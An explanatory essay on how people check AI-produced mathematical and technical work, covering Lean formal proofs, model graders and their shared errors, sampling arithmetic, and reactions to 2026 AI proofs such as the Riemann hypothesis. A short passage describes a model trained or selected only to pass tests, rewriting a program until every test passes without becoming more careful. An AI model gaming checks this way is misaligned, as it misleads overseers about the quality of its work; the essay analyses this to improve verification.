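The cost rule also needs the reviewers' error rates, which are hard to measure because somebody has to know the right verdict. Disagreement between reviewers can indicate errors, as when maintainers in METR's study rejected human patches that their projects had already merged. In the 2026 study *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two human reviewers of the same scientific paper shared only 3.4% of their criticisms, and 81.8% of the criticisms made only by AI reviewers were correct. Human reviewers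 evidently leave out many valid points, though they may have noticed some and thought them too minor to mention.

Help from a language model can make people faster without making them more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which a model's explanations saved people time but led them to accept convincing falsehoods. They also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

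Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers have also lost an easy check, which was to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful research. This worked tolerably while good writing took effort, but a language model can now write up bad research as well as good research. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

### Whether AI makes checking cheaper

AI can also reduce the work of checking by producing certificates. A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem, and writing one used to take experts so long that most mathematicians didn't try. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised it in about a fifth of that time, according to Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem*. Once such a proof exists, anyone can check it again with little effort, as happened with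 the Riemann proof.

This saves work on the steps of the proof, but people still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, and they may also want to read the argument. Mathematicians told NPR that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was very difficult to read, although they believed the proof was correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

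Preparation can also make checking faster, as Wei points out. With an answer key, a teacher can mark a mathematics answer immediately, and with good tests, a programmer doesn't have to read every program. Suppose it takes 10 hours to write the tests and a minute to run them on each program, while reading a program takes 30 minutes. The tests save time if there are at least 21 programs to check, provided that testing is as reliable as reading. AI can help write the tests, but its mistakes about what the programs should do may end up in them.

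Language models can also review work directly, which takes little effort but is less reliable than a formal check. After a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference, 53.9% of survey respondents found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews left out points that a person would probably have caught (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

### Whether AI will solve easily checked tasks first

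Wei, an AI researcher, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law" and lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. He predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

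The reasoning is plausible because a developer can reward a model millions of times for passing a check that takes little time or compute. AlphaEvolve's results and the formal proofs of 2026 support it, although a proof checker gives only a pass or a fail. Wei also notes that AI has solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. This is weaker evidence, since researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to check. To show that ease of checking matters, one would have to compare tasks that are equally hard for people but differ in how easy they are to check.

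Being easy to check also doesn't guarantee that a problem can be solved. Factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes has the first four properties, but the check doesn't show how close a wrong guess is, and no known method for ordinary computers can find the factors in a reasonable time. Wei allows for such cases by limiting his prediction to problems that are possible to solve. This makes the prediction hard to refute, since anyone can say that a problem AI has failed to solve may be impossible.

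Some tasks are only partly easy to judge. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. They can see whether photographs appear, but not whether a stranger could read private messages. A model trained only on what users can see could learn to build websites that look right but are insecure.

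## What remains when only part of an answer can be checked

Many answers resemble the website, with some parts that are easy to check and others that are not. Suppose a delivery company asks a language model how to plan its vans' routes and receives a research report. The report contains a program, a lemma (a smaller result that supports a larger one), a claim about earlier research and a prediction about fuel. The company can split the report and check each part separately:

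| Part | Check | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The program's routes visit every address exactly once | 3,000 random sets of addresses | the program fails on less than about 0.1% of such sets |
| The method's routes are never more than twice as long as the shortest | a Lean proof | the lemma, as stated in Lean |
| Nobody has published such a guarantee before | a literature search | the claim, but only weakly, because a search can miss papers |
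| The company will spend less on fuel | a trial with real vans | the prediction, for similar routes and traffic |

In this case the third claim is false, but the lemma is still true and the program still works. Nicos Christofides described a fast method with a better guarantee in 1976. Its routes are at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

The links between the parts of a report need checking as well as the parts. The company may want to conclude that its vans will never drive more than twice as far as they need to, but neither the tests nor the Lean proof establishes this. The lemma is about a method described in Lean, and the tests confirmed only that the program visits every address, so someone still has to confirm that the program uses that method. The lemma also assumes that the drive from A to B is as long as the drive from B to A, which is false in a city with one-way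 streets.

### Conditional results

Sometimes the unchecked part is a lemma that the rest of the argument needs. The result is then conditional: if the lemma holds, so does the theorem. In Lean, an author can write the lemma into the statement as an assumption:

```
theorem main_result (h : KeyLemma) : Conclusion := ...
```

If Lean accepts the completed proof, `Conclusion` follows from `KeyLemma`, but `KeyLemma` remains unchecked. Someone who is 80% confident in the lemma should be at least 80% confident in the theorem. The figure can be higher because the theorem could be true even if the lemma is false. So a counterexample to the lemma would remove this support for the theorem without refuting it.

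Mathematicians often publish conditional results on purpose. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers and proved that it always works if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Other mathematicians could check his argument without knowing whether the hypothesis was true. The formal proof of 2026 also covers a generalised form, so Miller's condition now appears to hold.

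### Samples and chains

When checking everything would take too long, a reader can check a random sample. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, 3 of them are wrong, and the reader checks 20. The chance that all 3 wrong steps are among the 80 unchecked ones is

(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.51,

so the reader finds at least one wrong step 49% of the time. If only one step is wrong, the reader finds it 20% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding an error, the reader would have to check 63 steps in the first case and 95 in the second. Since one bad step can sink a proof, a sample of 20 good steps is weak evidence that the proof is sound.

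Sampling works much better for a list of separate facts, such as the dates of several thousand battles, than for a proof. If a reader checks 100 dates at random and finds 5 wrong, the error rate for the whole list is probably between about 2% and 11%. The list is still useful because one wrong date doesn't affect the others, whereas a proof may establish nothing if 5% of its steps are wrong.

Small doubts add up along a chain of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For 100 steps it is 37%. If the errors are not independent, the chance for 20 steps can be anywhere from 80%, when no two errors occur together, to 99%, when the steps are either all right or all wrong. If Lean has verified 15 of the 20 steps, only five remain uncertain, and the chance that the whole argument is sound rises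 to 95%, again assuming independent errors.

These are the chances that the argument contains no mistake. The chance that its conclusion is true may be higher, because people can often repair a wrong step.

A reader can check the steps that the conclusion depends on, rather than a random sample. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from Pharos, a team of AI agents that looks for proofs. While searching for a new proof of a known theorem in geometry, the agents collected 273 statements that a model grader had accepted. The final proof used only 4 of them, so a reader checking the proof can ignore the other 269.

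### When the checked parts are evidence for the rest

Success on the checked parts is evidence for the unchecked ones if errors in both have a common cause, such as carelessness. Suppose half of all reports are careful, with 2% of their statements wrong, and half are careless, with 30% wrong. Before checking anything, a reader should expect 16% of a report's statements to be wrong. If ten statements chosen at random all turn out to be right, the chance that the report is a careful one rises from 50% to

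0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 97%,

and the expected error rate among the remaining statements falls to about 3%.

This calculation assumes that the checked and unchecked statements are alike. A model that does arithmetic well may still invent references, so ten correct sums give little reason to trust the references it lists.

The inference also fails if someone has selected or trained the generator on the checked parts alone. Suppose the model in the delivery example kept rewriting its program until every test passed, then wrote its prediction about fuel once. The program would eventually pass whether the work was careful or careless, so the pass leaves the chance of a careful report at 50% and the expected error rate for the prediction at 16%.

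Training can have the same effect. If developers reward a model only for passing tests, it may become excellent at passing them without making better predictions about fuel. Some of what it learns, such as reading instructions closely, may carry over, but somebody has to check the kind of work that wasn't rewarded to find out.

A sample is more informative if the reader chooses it after the report is finished, because the generator then can't have put more effort into the sampled parts than into the others.

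### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could be wrong.

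The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Because the three share one mistake, they shouldn't count as independent failures when estimating how often the model is wrong. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

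Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent. The claimed result in one family is that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This result relies on two others from the release, and Xie lists an unrefereed paper from August among the outside sources for one of them. If the main argument, the two supporting results and the August paper each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be about 66%.

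A large formalisation doesn't always include the main result. One family concerns the ionisation conjecture, which limits how many extra electrons an atom can hold. Xie found more than 1,000 Lean files for it, all about companion results. Another family has a Lean proof of a theorem about how closely fractions can approximate π, and Xie judged its formal statement faithful. But the manuscript didn't cite the closest earlier work, from 1981 and 2014, and the Lean proof doesn't show how much of the argument is new.

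Xie used AI to read each family and did not compile any of the Lean code. Xie originally labelled 19 of the 38 families as having a formalised main result, but this label means only that the repository appeared to contain one.

Whether the formalised results are good evidence for the others depends on why the others have no Lean proof. Suppose that 84 of every 100 results are right, and that OpenAI managed to formalise half of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. All 42 formalised results are then right, but only 42 of the other 58 (72%) are. That is lower than the 84% for the release as a whole, because only right results were formalised.

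If OpenAI had instead picked 42 results at random and formalised every one, readers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the results were wrong. Readers can't easily tell which case is closer to the truth, because a missing Lean proof may mean that nobody tried or somebody tried and failed.

The formalised and unformalised results also tend to come from different fields. By Xie's labels, seven of the nine families in combinatorics and complexity had a formalised main result, compared with two of the nine in number theory and arithmetic geometry. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was verified in Lean, Infobae reports. Success in combinatorics is weaker evidence about number theory than success in number theory would be.

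OpenAI's earlier release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had Lean proofs for all ten results. This shows that OpenAI's models can solve hard problems, but not how often they are right when no Lean proof exists.

The share of published results that are wrong also depends on how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose the model solved 300 of them, and the company's screening passed 95% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It would pass 285 right solutions and 74 wrong ones, so 21% of the published results would be wrong. If the model had solved the same 300 out of only 1,000 problems, about 5% would be wrong. Andrew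 Sutherland, who checked the Riemann proof, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well.

Outside checking so far suggests that mistakes are common but often repairable. Liu helped develop OSVerify, a system of AI agents that looks for mistakes in written proofs. It found a non-trivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The preprints weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the whole release. Sutherland expects most of the 722 manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

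### Kerger's lower bound

A single paper can also be partly formalised. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) is about finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function using only its values at chosen points. If the function depends on d numbers, any method needs roughly d² values in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 numbers, that is on the order of a million values.

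Kerger says that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved the problem. Kerger then checked the argument by hand and published a Lean verification of the lower bound, the claim that no method can work with fewer values.

The title claims more than the lower bound proved in Lean. Closing the gap also requires a matching upper bound, which comes from a method that needs no more than about d² values. The Lean proof doesn't supply such a method, so a reader who wants to check the title's claim also has to check the upper bound.

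The preprint also says that the model first proved the lower bound for an error tolerance on the order of d⁻³, then for one on the order of d^(−1/2). When d = 100, these are roughly one in a million and one in ten. The second version is much stronger because it shows that even a rough answer requires d² values, and a more precise one can't require fewer. It therefore matters which tolerance appears in the Lean statement. Both versions are also worst-case bounds, so the functions in a particular engineering job may be easier.

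*Lower Bounds for Randomized Linear-Oracle Optimization over Strongly Convex Sets* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted work was checked with symbolic calculations, numerical tests, and machine-checked proofs "for the results covered by the formalization". Such a report is most useful when it also lists which check applies to each theorem.

### Model graders

When part of an answer has no test or formal proof, people often ask a language model to judge it. OpenAI did something like this in February 2026 for First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' current research. An internal model wrote the proofs and exchanged messages with ChatGPT, partly to verify them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after experts responded, OpenAI thought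 that at least five of the ten proofs were probably right, but one that it had been confident about was wrong.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) investigated when model graders succeed. They gave 15 models 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning, all with known answers. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models got it right. Without the answer key, each model then graded eight answers per problem from every model, with four right and four wrong where possible.

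The graders accepted more of the right answers on easy problems than on hard ones. A grader that tries to solve a hard problem itself can get it wrong and then reject a right answer because it differs from its own. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the graders rejected, which depended more on which model had written them. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers the graders caught, as Iyengar also found.

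A stronger grader helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, weaker graders did about as well, and on hard ones, a grader's strength made little difference until that strength passed a threshold. Screening by GPT-4o reduced the accuracy gap between a small and a larger model of the same family by 75.7%, largely because the small model's mistakes were easier to catch.

These results are discouraging for the unchecked parts of a research report. When a strong model writes about a hard problem, a grader is more likely to reject correct claims and miss errors. The study used GPT-4o and models of up to 72 billion parameters, so newer graders may do better, but newer generators may also make subtler mistakes.

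### Questioning by a second model

A grader can also question the generator before giving a verdict. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested this in *Trust but Verify*, with language models in both roles. They used the idea of an interactive proof, which they had earlier applied to human checkers. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five specific claims. The second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover can defend the claim or change its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 rounds. The system reports an answer as reliable only if the second model accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

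They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions:

| Prover and questioner | Share of answers reported as reliable | Of these, correct | Of the others, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | about 54% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | about 63% |

By these figures, each pair answered about 77% or 78% of all the questions correctly, so the GPT pair's reliable answers were more accurate because it reported fewer of them. About 2 of the roughly 85 answers it reported were wrong, so its true error rate could be as high as 8%.

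The method failed with weaker pairs on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. With some pairs, accepted answers were only as likely to be right as rejected ones, or less likely. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to questioners that knew too little about the subject. They could discover the problem only because they had the correct answers. Someone using the same method on an open question would still see answers accepted and rejected, and could not tell from this that the method was failing.

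### What a verdict rests on

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, classifies checks by the source of the standard they apply, which Yin calls the anchor:

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | a language model's own judgement | nothing |
| L1 | fixed rules taken from the problem or the code | that the answer follows those rules |
| L2 | known answers, measurements or running a program | that a proposed answer is correct |
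| L3 | a method that settles one property completely | that it is correct and nothing is missing |
| L4 | a proof system for a whole field | the same throughout that field |
| L5 | a complete check of any property whatever | impossible |

L2 and L3 differ because a check can confirm every proposed answer without revealing that another is missing. For example, a model asked for all solutions of x² = 5x may answer x = 5. Substituting 5 gives 25 on both sides, so the answer passes, but 0 is also a solution. Rewriting the equation as x(x − 5) = 0 shows that these are the only two solutions. Yin argues that claims about the open world, such as a medical diagnosis, can reach L2 at best, because no method can list everything that might have been missed.

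By this classification, a check by a second language model is still at L0. The second model is separate from the first but not independent of it, because both can make the same mistakes for the same reasons. A proof in Lean is at L4, but if a model also wrote the formal statement, the match between that statement and the original problem is at L0.

Yin's question about where the standard comes from is useful, but the level alone doesn't show how often a check fails. Three weak tests of a program would count as L2, while a model grader that people had tested on thousands of similar answers would stay at L0. Yin offers the levels mainly as a conceptual scheme, and classified 11 of the survey's 17 papers only from their abstracts. In two of the four case studies, mathematics and code generation, the verification method did not improve accuracy.

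### Errors that graders share

Similar models share errors because they were trained on much of the same text by similar methods. A grader may therefore accept a false lemma written by a related model. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that grading works particularly well when the generator and the grader come from different model families.

Liu describes a case from a paper he co-authored on a long-standing conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a GPT-6 Astra agent found no mistake in an early draft. OSVerify then found one, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had had an independent 30% chance of finding the mistake, all twelve would have missed it only 1.4% of the time. More likely, all the reviewers had almost no chance of finding it, at least when they read the paper in the usual way.

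OSVerify examines a proof part by part, and a second agent confirms or dismisses each suspected error. The older model's success suggests that how a grader searches can matter more than how strong the grader is. But this is a single case that Liu chose, and he has an interest in showing that the system works.

### Calibrating a grader

A model grader becomes more useful once people have measured its error rates on answers already checked by a more reliable method, such as Lean or a panel of experts.

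Liu reports such measurements for collections of proofs that others had already marked as valid or invalid. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, and had to keep false rejections to at most 5%. The table shows how many invalid proofs they caught:

| Method | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
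| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that the single judge could meet the limit on false rejections only by accepting everything. On the First Proof problems, the best method still accepted 37.7% of invalid proofs. If 70% of unchecked proofs are valid, about 85% of those this method accepts will be valid. This is a real improvement, but it gives far less assurance than a Lean proof would.

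The measurements are also rough. The First Proof collection has only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows one false rejection, and the true false rejection rate could be as high as about 13%.

The 722 manuscripts can help calibrate graders of research done by AI. The theorems in the formalised ones are true, so these manuscripts can help show how often a grader rejects good work. People still have to confirm that each written proof is sound, because the Lean proof may use a different argument, as the Cambridge team found for Navier–Stokes. To learn how often a grader accepts bad work, they also need wrong proofs, such as those in the withdrawn manuscripts. They can make more by inserting mistakes into good proofs, though these may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes.

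Without such measurements, a grader's verdict is hard to interpret. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release. The model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". This may be a correct warning, or it may be what the model usually writes about a surprising proof it can't follow. Giving it several equally surprising proofs known to be right would help distinguish these explanations.

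People have to measure the error rates again for each new generator and each new kind of claim, since a grader that judges proofs well may be unreliable on claims about delivery vans. To calibrate a grader for the company's fuel prediction, someone would have to compare its verdicts on many earlier predictions with the fuel bills.

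## Results that are checked but that nobody understands

Someone who accepts a theorem because a machine verified its proof has good reason to think it is true, but may have no idea why. Mathematicians faced this situation long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

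### The four-colour theorem

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because someone could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, all more complicated than this one. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them, and that none can occur in such a map, so no such map exists. They did much of the work of showing that the list was complete by hand, but ruling out the arrangements took a computer over 1,000 hours.

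In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians can *survey* an ordinary proof, that is, read it through and see that each step follows. Nobody could do this with the computer's part. People believed that part because they had found computers reliable, so Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem rests partly on experiment, as in physics.

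Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his results in the usual way, but later he just announces some of them, and the Martians start accepting "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was a step of the same form. It is better supported, because people have evidence that computers work, but that evidence is about machines.

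Paul Teller replied in 1980 that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable. Surveying is one way people find out that they have a proof, and using a computer is another. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations that people accept because they trust whoever did them. The history of the four color theorem supports these replies. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that any mathematician could survey, but nobody showed that it was wrong until Percy Heawood did in 1890.

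In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Tyler Burge argued that a person can know a theorem from a computer *a priori*, that is, with a justification that doesn't depend on experience. He denied that using a machine makes the knowledge experimental. Someone who reads a proof in a book uses her eyes to get access to the argument, but what she sees is not her reason for believing the theorem. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what they understand others to be telling them, unless they have a reason for doubt, because intelligible statements normally come from a rational source. He extended this entitlement to computers.

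The exception for doubt matters for language models, which can produce a false birthday as fluently as a true one. It also applies to proof checkers. Someone who has heard that Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture has a reason for doubt until they learn that the developers fixed the bug and that other checkers give the same result. People learn this from experience, as Tymoczko would expect. But this doesn't make a machine-checked theorem less certain than one whose proof people have surveyed, since people also know from experience that readers miss mistakes.

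### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After four years of work, a panel of twelve referees said they were "99% certain" that it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. They were less than fully certain because they had run out of energy to check the rest, not because they doubted a particular step.

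Hales therefore announced Flyspeck in January 2003, a project to write out the whole proof for a computer to check. He and his colleagues finished in August 2014. The Indian Express reports his estimate that the project took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

Hales already understood his strategy when he began Flyspeck, so the formal proof mainly added certainty. The same was true in September 2026, when Claude took 11 days to formalise a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists had studied for three decades. But mathematicians were certain that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct before they understood it.

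### Truth, explanation and ideas

A person can know that a result is true without knowing why, and can know why without being able to use the ideas elsewhere. For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone could know from a proof checked in Lean that the first n odd numbers add up to n². To see why, they can picture a 3 × 3 square of dots. Enlarging it to 4 × 4 takes an L-shaped border of 7 dots, and each further border needs two more dots than the last. Someone who can use the idea elsewhere might add layers to a cube in the same way. The first four layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so their running totals are cubes, such as 1 + 7 + 19 = 27 = 3³.

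An idea can be useful even when the result it came from is not established. Kempe's proof was wrong, but Appel and Haken built on its central idea. A result can also be useful without a satisfying explanation. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used the four-colour theorem to prove another case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a more general claim about colouring networks. Likewise, the many results that were conditional on the Riemann hypothesis now hold whether or not anyone understands Alpöge and Claude's proof of it.

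But most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, and they hoped to learn something from its proof. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Checking a proof doesn't show whether it contains either. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that researchers who studied OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine.

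### Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof while others were still checking the code, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He became that confident within hours, while the Kepler referees needed four years, because he relied on Lean's record and didn't need to read the argument. He later said he was excited but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. According to IlSoftware.it, he wanted more because establishing a theorem doesn't explain why it is true, and people still have to find the essential ideas in an enormous formalisation.

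Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. There is a strong case for this view. Authors normally take responsibility for explaining their arguments, but here a private company's unreleased model produced much of the argument, and other mathematicians are left to explain it. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, had made a similar complaint before the Riemann proof appeared, objecting to companies that published masses of unverified proofs and left researchers to check them without pay. Researchers don't have to check Alpöge's proof themselves, because his Lean code does that.

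Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He also admitted that the code was messy and said he had not wanted to attach a poor write-up to such a problem, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. If he had waited until he understood everything, nobody else could have started studying the proof until then.

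Conrad had once supervised Alessandro Masullo, who released his own unfinished proof on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. Conrad considered it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said that the draft was not fit to submit. It runs to 940 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers can ask Masullo what his argument means but can't yet be sure that it works, which is the opposite of their problem with Alpöge and Claude's proof.

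The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the AI proof is mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. This is a good objection if the purpose of mathematics is for people to work things out. It has less force for someone who needs the Riemann hypothesis to prove another theorem, because that person only needs to know that the hypothesis is true.

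International Business Times Australia reports that Martin Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute called Alpöge's release "an announcement of historic significance" and expected that understanding the proof would take time. The institute's prize rules predate AI, and one difficulty in applying them is deciding who deserves credit. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude then outpaced him. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compares the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

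The other difficulty is what the rules mean by general acceptance. The proof may already qualify on this point if mathematicians only have to believe that the theorem is true, but not if they have to understand the argument. This distinction mattered little when mathematicians usually came to believe a proof by studying it. The rules also require publication, and by December no journal had published a complete readable account.

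### Progress towards a readable proof

Alpöge predicted in his announcement that others would simplify the argument massively, perhaps immediately. Five days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

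*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The first uses number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, throughout ranges from some large number Y to Y^(3/2). The second shows that if the zeta function had a zero with a real part above 1/2, some of these sums would exceed the limit. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros with a real part below 1/2, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, because any such zero would have a partner with a real part above 1/2.

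The last two stages use well-understood methods, and most of the difficulty lies in the first. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing an account in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI systems. His draft grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the draft derives the hypothesis from an upper limit of this kind, but the limit rests on thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the draft proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the derivation but cannot yet learn from the draft why the limit holds.

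Lean doesn't check the draft's prose, so mathematicians also have to make sure that the prose explains the argument in the code. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper appears to describe a different proof from the one Lean checked.

### Relying on other people's checks

Most people who believe that the Riemann hypothesis is proved have never run a proof checker. A newspaper reader relies on a reporter, who relies on a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose members rely partly on one another. The reader has to trust that someone ran the check, used the right file, and knew how to use the tools and interpret the results.

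Such chains can pass on mistakes. Alpöge had described the proof as 250,000 pages long, and he later explained that this was a joke he hadn't expected people to take literally. The Week gave the page count as the length of his solution, and Business Standard gave it as the length of a human-readable explanation, which didn't exist. The figure of 17 million lines was safer to repeat, because anyone could download the files and count the lines.

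Publishing what others need to repeat a check shortens the chain in the same way. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he ran into, so a skeptical reader with enough computing power can run the check himself. Readers who don't run it benefit too, because a false report would be easy to expose.

Identical builds help show that everyone checked the same proof. The dozens of people who built Alpöge's library all got the same exported file, according to the communities' statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. An isolated rebuild at MIT matched byte for byte, Xataka reports. If a checker accepts one person's exported file, the verdict also applies to any identical file that someone else builds from the published code. Identical builds don't help if the published code has a fault, because every build would then have the same fault.

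Logs also let readers see the weak points of a check. Rubinstein checked the original proof with Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, the company that announced the proof. Readers worried by this can run the scripts without Claude or look at Andrew Sutherland's separate checks. When Rubinstein checked the shorter proof, his university's computers didn't allow Comparator's sandbox. He disclosed this and noted that Sutherland's runs with the sandbox had given the same result.

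Even someone who repeats every check has to trust the experts who examined Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis and the programmers who wrote the checkers, unless they can examine that work themselves. But an outsider can test a report about Lean more easily than a referee's report, because repeating a machine check takes computing skill and some hours or days of computer time, while repeating the Kepler referees' work would take years of specialist study.

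### Whether understanding is needed

One argument for accepting checked results without understanding them is that mathematicians already do something similar. Kevin Buzzard points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that some papers have twenty authors who each understand their own part, while nobody understands the whole. Rejecting such results would mean giving up a good deal of existing mathematics. Expert understanding also doesn't guarantee that a proof is right. Wiles understood his argument for Fermat's Last Theorem better than anyone when he announced it in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to repair.

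A result can also guide the search for an explanation. In August 2026, Anthropic published an attempt by Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which failed but made progress on a related problem. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed that progress by a more intuitive method and went further. He compared Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there.

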